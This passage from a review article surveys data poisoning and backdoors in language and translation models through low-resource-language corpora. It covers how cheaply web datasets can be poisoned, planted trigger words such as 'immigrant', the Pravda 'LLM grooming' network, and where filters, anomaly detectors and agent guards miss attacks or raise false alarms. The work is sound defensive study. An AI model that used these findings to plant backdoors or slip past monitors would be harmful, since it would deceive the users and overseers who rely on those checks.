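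For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. The researchers bought several domains to count how many people still downloaded the datasets, but served no images from those domains. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack and found none. In a simulated attack on a model trained on LAION-400M, 1,000 altered images made it misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

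This low price doesn't apply to text from Common Crawl, which stores the contents of each page and not just its address, so buying a domain later can't change what the archive already holds. Alber and colleagues' five-dollar figure for false vaccine articles covers only the writing, and none of these studies gives the full price of getting a text document into a corpus, including hosting, accounts and failed attempts.

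Poisoning image datasets has since become harder. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. But three newer datasets were released without hashes, and the check also rejects files with harmless changes. In a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

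For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order or delaying the release of each copy until volunteers had time to correct it. Wikimedia staff acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to how the copies are made. A delay would help less in a language with few volunteers.

### Can an outsider write the text?

An attacker who wants to poison a small language's corpus needs text in that language, and language models may now supply it. In *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach*, Kucharavy, Seppey and colleagues (2025) tested this with Walliserdeutsch, a Swiss German dialect with about 100,000 speakers, to see whether an outsider could pose as a local on social media. The dialect has no standard spelling and little public writing, and most other German speakers can't understand it.

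Four native speakers wrote short news-like posts, first by hand and then with a Llama 2 chat model. Four French speakers from the same canton, who recognise the dialect but generally can't write it, also produced posts with the model. The native speakers then rated a mixture of posts for the quality of the dialect and for how likely it was that a person had written them. They easily spotted the posts written with Llama 2, and rated those prompted by native speakers as low as those prompted by French speakers.

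A French-speaking expert then trained a smaller Llama 3 model on 15 short texts in the dialect. The native speakers still gave its posts low marks for quality, but two of the four judged them as likely to be written by humans as real speakers' posts. The three French-speaking raters, who had been able to pick out the earlier machine-written posts, couldn't reliably tell these from genuine ones.

Some of the model's mistakes were probably hard to recognise because it often slipped into standard German or another Swiss dialect, as people who write Walliserdeutsch also do. Similar errors might stand out more in a language with a settled written form. Walliserdeutsch is also related to German, which language models handle well, and Kucharavy and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other small languages.

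The study had seven raters, enough to show that such a deception is possible but too few to estimate how often it would work. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, though they still have trouble with some small languages, as Gemini did with Romansh.

An attacker may not need to fool people, because software does most of the selection. Wang and colleagues made poisoned sentences by token replacement, and nearly all of them passed language identification. GPT-3.5 had written many of those sentences, and the researchers don't report having a native speaker check the Javanese. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model may learn less from clumsy text, even if the text passes.

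MULTIDISIN, a policy report from Dublin City University, describes the same trade-off for disinformation in general. Language models make it cheaper to produce false text in many languages, but they write worst in low-resource ones. Software for detecting false text is also least accurate in low-resource languages, so an outsider's poor Fijian could get past a filter that would catch equally poor English.

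## Has text in small languages already been corrupted?

Text in small languages has already been corrupted on a large scale, though most of the known damage was accidental. Much of the text collected for these languages is in the wrong language or is poor machine translation, and one teenager wrote thousands of encyclopedia articles in a language they didn't speak. Deliberate distortion is harder to prove. Even when a corpus is obviously bad, showing that the bad text changed a model's output takes further evidence.

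### An audit of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages checked samples from five public datasets built from the web. They read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair, and marked every line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. They were asked to be lenient, and they used dictionaries and web searches for languages that none of them knew.

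In 15 of the corpora, none of the sampled lines were correct, and in 87, fewer than half were. The researchers deliberately chose many of the smallest corpora, so these proportions don't apply to the datasets as a whole. In mC4, a dataset used to train language models, 72% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% when larger languages counted for more. A developer who read a random sample of the whole dataset would mostly see good text in English, Russian and a few other large languages.

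Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, and another dataset's translations into Zambian Sign Language were copies of the English. Other errors looked more like poisoned data. One paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A system trained on such pairs might learn to swap names and countries. But these mistakes differ from one pair to the next, and Peng and colleagues found that scattered errors do less harm than one repeated falsehood.

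### Have newer corpora improved?

Newer corpora are better in some languages. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers inspect an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages in their 2025 collection. Few documents were in the wrong language, but the Bosnian text was mostly Serbian and the Asturian text was often Spanish. The inspectors disagreed more about whether text sounded natural. One Czech inspector marked 34% of documents as unnatural, while another marked only 1%.

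Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, fared worse. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker judge 100 examples from each available corpus in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*. The results for six of the corpora follow.

| Corpus | Examples in the corpus | Usable in the sample | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | 8.7 million | 1% | Unusable noise |
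| WikiMatrix (with English) | 10,435 | 25% | Wrong translations and other noise |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million | 12% | Related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | Various, including Romanian car adverts |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | Near-identical Wikipedia stubs written by bots |
| OLDI Seed (with English) | 6,193 | 99% | Almost none |

HPLT 3.0 is the collection of Oepen and colleagues, so the software that did well in most of the 23 inspected languages failed badly in Lombard. The percentages are rough because they come from samples of 100, and the true share of usable pairs in NLLB could be as high as about 5%. Judgements also vary, since Kreutzer and colleagues had found only 12% of WikiMatrix's Lombard-English pairs usable. The annotator counted each template in the CulturaX stubs as good text only once, although the stubs weren't wrong.

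If only 1% of NLLB's 8.7 million Lombard pairs are real translations, planted pairs compete with about 87,000 clean ones. Anyone checking a sample for poison would also have to distinguish it from the other bad pairs, which make up about 99% of the data.

Corpora for small languages are often corrupted because software confuses the language with a larger relative. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2, they found that in about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the language's characteristic words. In some corpora, over 90% of the text came from a larger related language. They then filtered the worst-affected languages, so the published corpora should be cleaner.

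Bad text can also weaken the filters meant to remove it. FineWeb2's software keeps a document only if it contains at least two of the language's most common words, and the list of those words comes from reference text such as Wikipedia. In some languages, the reference text contained so much English that many of the "common words" were English, and the researchers had to correct for this.

### How much of the web is machine-translated?

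*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) grouped web sentences that were translations of one another. The collection has 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from crawls made between 2017 and 2020. Sentences in the ten largest languages belonged to groups covering an average of four languages, compared with 8.6 for sentences in the ten smallest.

Translations were worse in groups that covered more languages. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sentences found in two languages to 68.3 for those found in eight or more. The researchers conclude that machines made most of the translations in the large groups, because few people would pay human translators for poor translations of the same text into so many languages. They could measure quality only between large languages, such as English, German and Chinese, so the conclusion is less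 certain for small ones.

The originals were often poor too. The researchers looked up 100 short English sentences from the conversation and opinion category that appeared in many languages. Most came from articles that took little expertise to write, on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles were probably meant to earn advertising money in as many languages as possible.

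About 57% of the sentences in the paper's collection had versions in three or more languages, but this figure doesn't apply to the whole web because the collection contains only sentences with at least one translation. On the web as a whole, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation. The proportion was much higher in some smaller languages, but the researchers could calculate it only for the 54 largest of the 90 languages. These figures include originals as well as translations, so they don't measure what percentage of the Fijian web is machine-made.

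The problem should be smallest in languages that no translation software covers. Fewer languages have that protection now than in 2020, because Google Translate and similar services have added many small languages. Developers also put machine-translated text into training sets on purpose, but they know which text is translated and can choose good originals. A crawler can't easily distinguish a machine translation from a page that a native speaker wrote.

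### The Scots and Greenlandic Wikipedias

Between 2013 and 2020, a teenager in the United States made more than 100,000 edits to the Scots Wikipedia, including about 23,000 new articles. According to the technology site Verdict, the teenager seems to have acted in good faith, replacing English words one at a time with Scots ones that were sometimes wrong, while keeping the English grammar.

People had noticed that the site read oddly, and in 2014 a journalist wrote that it sounded like someone speaking English with a Scottish accent. But little changed until August 2020, when a Reddit user called Ultach described the problem in a long post, as Gizmodo's *Alleged Teen Brony Has Filled the Scots Wiki* reported. The teenager apologised, Scots speakers helped review the site, and volunteers deleted most of the affected articles. The site had about 55,000 articles in 2018 and has about 34,000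 now.

Anyone who trained a model on a copy of the Scots Wikipedia from those years probably included some of this text. It may have been more harmful than the random mismatches in WikiMatrix, because one person made the same kinds of mistakes thousands of times.

Machine translation produced much of the bad text on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the site in 20 years. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the Wikimedia Language Committee explains that experimental translators and later tools such as Google Translate had often produced nonsense. The site's only active administrator, an academic who knew the language, had to find and delete it. The committee decided to close the site in September 2025 and moved the remaining articles to Wikimedia's incubator, where a community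 could revive them.

Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that volunteers in four African languages estimate that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that over two-thirds of its longer pages contained machine-translated passages. It worries that machine translators learn from these pages, produce more bad text, and then learn from that. This could happen, but the Greenlandic case shows only that bad translations entered Wikipedia, not that machine translators learned from them.

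The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor measure of how well volunteers can check them. Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the Cebuano Wikipedia has over six million articles, almost all made by one bot. The Gujarati Wikipedia has about 30,800 articles, but in May 2026 it had only 84 active editors and three administrators. Gujarati, an Indian language, has tens of millions of speakers, so even a widely spoken language can have very few people watching for bad edits.

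Machine translation is less of a problem when someone corrects it. The Open Knowledge Association pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Its founder reports in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that, in a review of 119 articles, translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publishing, and 5% to 6% of the errors had altered the meaning. According to Diff, articles written in Indian languages with Wikipedia's own translation tool are deleted less often than those written from scratch. The Greenlandic site had almost nobody to make such corrections.

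### Has the bad text changed any models?

There is some evidence that poor data make translation worse. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of a 124-language translation model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar material. Across 21 languages, translations into English tended to be better for languages with a higher share of correct text (a correlation of 0.44). Translation quality correlated more strongly with corpus size (0.66) and most strongly with an estimate of the number of correct sentences (0.73).

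This is only a correlation, and languages with clean data may have other advantages. When the model translated out of English, the correlation with data quality fell to 0.32, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only general quality, so it doesn't show whether the model repeated any particular error.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, tested the effect more directly by removing suspect text and retraining. They filtered wrong-script characters and near-duplicate articles out of every Wikipedia except the English one. This removed 29% of all articles and 12% of the text. Removing exact duplicates alone eliminated almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's articles. Many of the duplicates contained only the word for "reference".

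The researchers then trained small models in 50 languages, once on all the text and once on the filtered text, and tested how well they sorted sentences by topic. In most languages, the two scores differed by less than five points. Filtering improved the Cebuano model's performance by 12% but hurt the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles, by a similar amount. When they instead adapted a larger multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering helped. Bad text may therefore help a model trained from scratch when there is little else to train on, but harm one that has already learned from other languages.

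Much of what the filter removed was repetitive, not false. The models classified text rather than writing it, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot would copy a bad translator's grammar. Not all small Wikipedias are bad, either. The researchers put 113 of the languages with the fewest resources in the best of their four quality groups, perhaps because a few dedicated editors look after those Wikipedias.

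Text from a small Wikipedia appears to have affected a chatbot's answer at a workshop in Taiwan. Participants asked Grok to consult the Wikipedia in Seediq, an Indigenous language, and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. According to Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), speakers could understand the result, but it mixed features of different dialects, which share a single language label. The organisers couldn't tell whether this happened because of how Grok looked up articles or because the request didn't specify a dialect. If the articles were responsible, they probably affected the answer through look-up, not training, and nothing suggests that anyone wrote them to mislead a machine.

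### Deliberate changes to an encyclopedia and to translators

The Croatian Wikipedia is the clearest case of deliberate corruption in a smaller language. An assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021 concluded that a group of editors had controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020. They used their administrator powers to block opponents and keep nationalist distortions in articles, including those about Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War.

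These articles were closer to planted falsehoods than anything in Scots or Greenlandic. People fluent in the language wrote them, they repeated a consistent story, and they stayed for years on a site that developers trust. Training sets that included copies of Wikipedia would have contained them, but the editors apparently wanted to persuade human readers. The assessment examined the encyclopedia and didn't test any models. Croatian also has far more text than most languages discussed here, and a model can learn competing accounts from closely related Bosnian and Serbian.

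Some online translators have offered outsiders a more direct route by letting users suggest better translations. In 2015, Microsoft apologised after its Bing translator turned "Daesh", an Arabic name for the Islamic State group, into "Saudi Arabia". According to press reports, the error came from user suggestions. The following year, Google Translate began turning the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. Google said its software had learned this automatically from patterns in documents.

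The Bing error may not have involved training, since a service can show a popular suggestion without changing its model. If Google's explanation is right, its error came from text the system learned from. But Ukrainians were using "Mordor" as an insult for Russia at the time, so the system could have learned it from ordinary writing. Neither company publicly identified an organised campaign, and Arabic and Ukrainian are not small languages.

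### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through web text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. They republish material from Russian state media and other sources, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In a February 2025 report, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, argued that the network's main audience was probably machines. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people behind the report, calls the method "LLM grooming".

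The network's small readership fits this theory. The Decoder cites figures of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. Publishing huge numbers of articles that hardly anyone reads makes more sense if they are meant for crawlers, although the network may instead have tried to reach people and failed.

A month later, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard described the network as targeting the material chatbots retrieve. Because the test covered finished products, many of which search the web, the 33% figure doesn't measure how much of the false content the models had learned in training.

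*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. The researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers attribute these references to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, so the chatbot uses whatever is there.

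The two studies used different claims and chatbots, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Thirteen questions is also a small sample. The explanations are compatible, because the network's owners could have built it to influence chatbots but succeeded mainly where other coverage was missing. In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard's own Sadeghi (2025) describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. If this is right, small languages should be vulnerable too, because they have so many gaps, but neither study measured this.

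In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published evidence about training in *Pravda in the pipeline*. The lab found that Common Crawl had stored about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still a tiny amount, since a single crawl contains around two billion pages.

To see whether propaganda had reached a model, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of a known article and had it continue the text. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had stored it at least 17 times. The lab couldn't meaningfully test for Pravda because most Pravda pages appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

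This is good evidence that the RT article, or copies of it, got into the training data. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the false claim when asked an ordinary question, or that RT published the article to influence models. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly entered the archive without their text, because it loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

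DFRLab cites the 250-document finding, but that concerned a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, not propaganda. Pravda's English articles compete with much ordinary reporting on the same events. The lab expects a stronger effect in languages with less text, where there is less competing reporting, but it tested only English articles.

### Is there a confirmed attack through a small language?

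None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone deliberately poisoning a model through a small language. The Scots and Greenlandic cases involve small languages, but the people responsible apparently meant no harm. The distortion in Croatian was deliberate but aimed at human readers. The Pravda network may well be targeting models, but the strongest evidence of its influence involves models looking up its pages rather than training on them.

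An attack would also be hard to confirm. Investigators would need to show that someone planted the text on purpose, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the model behaves differently because of it. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on the text. To show that the text changed the model's behavior, they would ideally compare the model with one trained without it.

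## What protects a corpus that few people can read?

Developers can guard against poisoning before, during and after training, but most of the methods need spare text, language software or fluent readers, all of which small languages lack. Developers also can't rely on a single method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports tests in which defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another.

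### Limits and records for each source

A simple precaution is to limit how much text any one website can contribute. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a chatbot safety filter whose developers did something similar with the collections of real requests they used as patterns for training examples. They wanted to keep the largest collections from dominating the data's style. Nobody appears to have measured how well such a limit prevents poisoning.

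The limit could remove much of the available text in a small language. Wikipedia supplies 59% of the documents in the Bashkir corpus described earlier, and cutting its share to 25% would mean discarding about 45% of the corpus. A targeted attack could still succeed. Xu and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned pairs for some words, and a limit of 1% per site would allow 400 pairs from a single site in a corpus of 40,000.

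Limits should work better against bulk operations such as the Slovak spam network. But that network spread its pages over 2,851 addresses, so developers would first have to notice that the addresses belonged together.

Developers can record where their training text came from without discarding any of it. If they store the address and date of every page, they can later remove everything from a bad site and see which models to retrain. For back-translated pairs, the record has to identify the original page. However, developers can't tell from these records which sites are bad.

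Developers should also keep these records separate from the training text. If a label appears only on text from one source, a model could learn to associate a planted behaviour with the label. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such labels before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this.

### How much would a speaker have to read?

Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers read up to 100 lines per corpus. That is enough to discover that half of a corpus is junk, but a small attack would probably escape them. If a fraction f of the lines contains poison, a random sample of n lines includes at least one of them with a probability of about

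1 − (1 − f)^n

In the Malay-Javanese experiment, about one pair in 420 contained poison. A random sample of 100 pairs would include a poisoned one 21% of the time, and a speaker would have to read about 1,260 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The speaker would also have to distinguish the poison from ordinary mistakes.

Checking the examples of particular words would take much less reading, because poison that is a tiny share of the corpus can be a large share of one word's examples. Xu and colleagues' corpus of talks had 33 clean examples of "immigrant". If an attacker added 32 poisoned ones, a speaker who read five of the 65 at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one bad translation.

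Knowing which words to check is difficult. Speakers could start with the names of politicians, ethnic groups, companies and medicines, including local names that an outside developer might miss. But an attacker can still choose a word that nobody thought to check.

The one advantage of the smallest corpora is that a person can read them in full. At 20 seconds each, 5,000 sentence pairs would take about 28 hours. The check would depend heavily on that reader, and the Croatian Wikipedia shows that the people in charge of checking a text can distort it themselves. A second, independent reader would reduce this risk if the developers could find one.

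### Filters for words with no counterpart

Software can do some of this checking. In the poisoned Einstein example, the English sentence contains "reprobate", which has no counterpart in the Basque. Wang, He and colleagues built a filter that looks for such words (*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, 2022).

1. Word-alignment software works out which words in the two languages translate each other and extracts matching pairs of short phrases.
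2. For each phrase pair that is common enough, the filter takes a sample of sentences and removes words from the translated phrase, or replaces the phrase with a more usual translation.
3. A language model, in this case GPT-2, scores how fluent each sentence is before and after the change.
4. If the change makes enough of the sentences more fluent, the filter discards every sentence pair that contains the suspicious phrase pair.

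The researchers tested the filter on translation from German and Czech into English. Each cell in the middle columns below gives the average attack success rate without and then with the filter. The last column shows how many of the discarded sentence pairs were poisoned.

| Attack | German to English | Czech to English | Poisoned share of discarded pairs (German, Czech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a word to the translation | 89% → 20% | 89% → 23% | 37%, 16% |
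| Adds a longer phrase | 83% → 41% | 78% → 76% | 23%, 3% |
| Replaces a word | 58% → 41% | 47% → 37% | 6%, 2% |
| Injects a word into English-only text | 34% → 5% | 38% → 13% | 24%, 27% |
| Smuggles a word through back-translation | 64% → 11% | 64% → 32% | 25%, 20% |

The filter worked best against single added words. Replacements are harder to detect because "stop refugees" is as fluent as "help refugees". The averages also combine very different results. Against longer phrases in German, the filter missed the attacks on "vaccine" and "immigrant" but stopped nearly all the others.

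Most of the pairs it discarded in these tests were clean, but this hardly mattered because there were few of them (around 300 in the replacement test) and BLEU stayed about the same. In a corpus of 5,000 pairs, 300 would be 6% of the text, although a smaller corpus might also produce fewer false alarms.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a good language model for the target language, and that word alignment may be worse for languages with less parallel text or more complex grammar. Translating from Fijian into English requires only an English language model. For translation into Fijian, developers would need a Fijian model, which they might have to train on the same crawled text that contains the poison. The model could then score the planted phrase as fluent. The researchers consider it very unlikely that someone would attack both the corpus and the language model. That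 assumption is reasonable for English but less so for a language whose text comes from a few websites.

The filter also skips phrase pairs that fall below a minimum count. If a Fijian or Basque word appears in many combinations or forms, each one may be too rare to reach that minimum.

### What a strict threshold removes

Raising a filter's threshold removes more poison only if the poison looks worse than genuine text. In the Malay-Javanese data, two standard filters often removed ordinary sentences more readily than planted ones. Even a much better filter could discard far more genuine pairs than poisoned ones, because so few pairs are poisoned. A filter that caught all 32 poisoned pairs in a corpus of 40,000 but wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would discard about 2,000 genuine translations.

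False alarms may also be most common in the text that developers need most. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of Pangram, an open model that detects AI-written text, set to flag 1% of the human writing in standard test sets. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only control web pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers counted any machine-written text on the control pages as a false alarm. Still, bilingual pages are a main source of parallel text, and a developer who trusted the detector could lose more than a quarter of them.

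Developers can discard doubtful English pages because they have plenty of others to use, but a strict filter on a small language may remove the only news reports or medical advice in the corpus. That could leave fewer clean examples to offset any poisoned ones the filter misses.

### Which clean examples help?

Earlier experiments partly support adding verified clean examples as a defense. In some tests, fine-tuning on clean translations removed most of the poison. Giving trusted sentence pairs extra weight weakened the back-translation attack, though Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this was only a partial solution. However, Clarke and colleagues made poison work by adding clean examples to it.

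The difference is whether the clean examples contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' clean examples didn't. Xu and colleagues' trigger was "immigrant", and 16 correct translations of it roughly doubled the number of poisoned pairs they needed.

Clarke and colleagues' clean examples also strengthened poison whose unusual content was visible in the text. In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird 600 times, and each answer was an obsolete American bird name from an 1838 book. A model trained on these examples answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, all answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 72%.

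Unrelated clean text usually did much less. General requests and answers had no effect in the bird experiment, and when the researchers used only such text in the experiment with German answers, the model never learned to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the strength of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The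 formula assumes that no clean example contains the trigger, so it doesn't apply to correct translations of a targeted word.

The original advice therefore holds for planted mistranslations, provided the examples contain the words an attacker might target. These mistranslations already work without extra clean text, and most sentences in an ordinary corpus lack the trigger, so adding more such sentences probably changes little. But the right examples take a lot of work to produce. Sixteen for each of 1,000 sensitive words would come to 16,000 sentences, and they might only double the attacker's work.

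Clarke and colleagues' finding matters more when poison is too weak or ambiguous to work alone. Suppose a stranger sends a developer a set of Basque requests and answers, and the developer tests it by training a model on that set alone. The model may behave normally, yet the backdoor could appear once the developer mixes the set with similar examples from trusted writers. The developer therefore needs to test the model trained on the final mixture too. So far the only evidence comes from two small fine-tuned language models and a small image classifier.

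### Tests by native speakers

Standard benchmarks detect backdoors poorly, since the poisoned models in *TUBA* scored almost as well as clean ones. Native speakers can instead check how a model translates sentences that contain likely targets. If a planted insult appears in 40% of translations that mention a particular politician, five sentences about that politician would have a 92% chance of revealing it. A few hundred sentences could therefore cover many names, but they would miss a trigger that nobody thinks to test.

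Developers sometimes use another language model to judge the answers, which is cheaper but less reliable in a small language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of harmful requests that takes two hours on one laptop and can be adapted to new languages. For one type of request, 24% of a Llama model's answers in Yoruba, only six answers, counted as unsafe. A machine had labelled them all, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them.

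*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gave human judgements precedence whenever people and the machine judge disagreed about whether a model had refused. It also found differences of up to 31 percentage points between two models in Kiswahili, so speakers may have to repeat their tests for each model. Both projects tested general safety and didn't look for poisoned data, but a search for planted answers would also need speakers.

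### Comparing answers across languages

A developer who doesn't read Tamil can translate the same passage into English from Tamil and from Indonesian. An insult that appears only in the translation from Tamil is a reason to investigate. This comparison would have worked on the poisoned Tamil data described earlier, because the planted words rarely affected other source languages. It would work less well against a backdoor like the one in GPT-4o, which spread to nearly every language tested.

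*Learn and Unlearn* (2024) uses a related method to find where a falsehood came from. The researchers took false claims that a model had learned, translated them into several languages and measured the model's perplexity in each. The claims were much more predictable in the language where the researchers had planted them, even after accounting for normal differences between languages. This worked for German and for Armenian, which has far less text online.

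The researchers' removal method requires the developer to know the false claim already. It also requires text in the right language, because it worked when the training examples included both English and the language of the original poison. If a falsehood concerns a Fijian village, there may be no reliable answer in any other language to compare it with.

A model's answers also often differ between languages without an attack. A model that is weak in Fijian will give many wrong answers in it, and speakers would have to work out which ones look deliberate.

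### Checking what users type

Developers can also try to detect triggers in users' requests. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) did this for English-to-German translation in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, using a reverse model trained on clean data. The reverse model estimates how probable the original sentence is, given its translation. If a trigger has caused an unrelated translation, that probability should be very low.

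Their method also makes a small change to the user's sentence, such as deleting a word or rephrasing it, and translates it again. The score is

(1 / length of x) × | log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′) |

where x is the original sentence, y is its translation, and x′ and y′ are the changed sentence and its translation. If the change removes the trigger, the translation returns to normal and the two probabilities differ sharply, which gives a high score.

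The method detected 88% to 98% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean ones across four kinds of trigger and two training sets. ONION, the filter for out-of-place words that failed in most languages in *TUBA*, did almost as well when the trigger was a nonsense word. With subtler triggers, it detected 52% to 67% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 37% to 48% of clean ones.

The attack in this test was easy to notice because it replaced the whole translation with one fixed sentence, and the training data had one poisoned example for every two clean ones. A translation that is correct except for the word "reprobate" would change the score much less. Sun and colleagues also had clean data to train the reverse model. In a small language, developers might have to train that model on the suspect corpus, and it could then learn the poison too.

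### False alarms in rare languages

Another kind of detector compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on ordinary text and raises an alarm if they differ too much. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors of this kind scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a more complex trigger, two of them scored close to 0.5.

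Honest text in a rare language can also cause unusual activity in the model, because the model has seen so little of it. A stricter threshold therefore catches more triggers but also blocks or delays more people who are only using their own language. A separate threshold for each language would help, but developers would need enough verified text in that language to know what normal activity looks like.

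Even a strict threshold might not catch every backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues argue that backdoors planted in pretraining can use the same mechanisms a model normally uses for language, in which case their activity may not look unusual. Probes for French also failed to detect the signal that Kulumba and colleagues studied.

Detectors seem to work better when developers train them on the language in question. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested software that detects models' false answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models answered far less accurately in the lower-resource languages, but the detectors' accuracy usually fell much less. When the researchers trained a detector that uses the model's internal activity only on English, it did poorly in the other languages.

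For factual questions, that detector was trained on about 2,000 labelled answers of each type, and volunteers might be able to produce that many in a smaller language. But Bengali and Urdu have far more text than Fijian, and the test didn't involve backdoors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, also reports that detectors based on internal activity still have trouble with inputs unlike those they were trained on.

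Published false-alarm rates for backdoor detectors in small languages are hard to find. The closest figures are for guards, models that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated users' requests into five languages and left everything else in English. The table shows the resulting percentage-point change in the share of safe actions blocked by four of the 19 guards.

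| Guard | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion parameters | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| ShieldAgent, 7 billion | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, often caused the most false alarms, but Swahili didn't, and Nemotron did almost as badly in German as in Amharic. Amharic is the only one of the five languages with a non-Latin script, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini's scores of zero don't show that it understands Amharic well, because it gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. The researchers couldn't read Swahili or Amharic and checked those translations by translating them back with software.

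A low false-alarm rate can be misleading on its own. Another of the guards, Nemotron Nano, blocked slightly fewer safe actions in Amharic than in English, but its miss rate for attacks was 7.4 percentage points higher. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the same problem in software that flags hateful messages. A system may rarely flag harmless messages in a language because it recognises little of that language, and someone who looked only at false alarms could conclude that it served speakers well. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the software was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar.

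### Removing backdoors nobody has found

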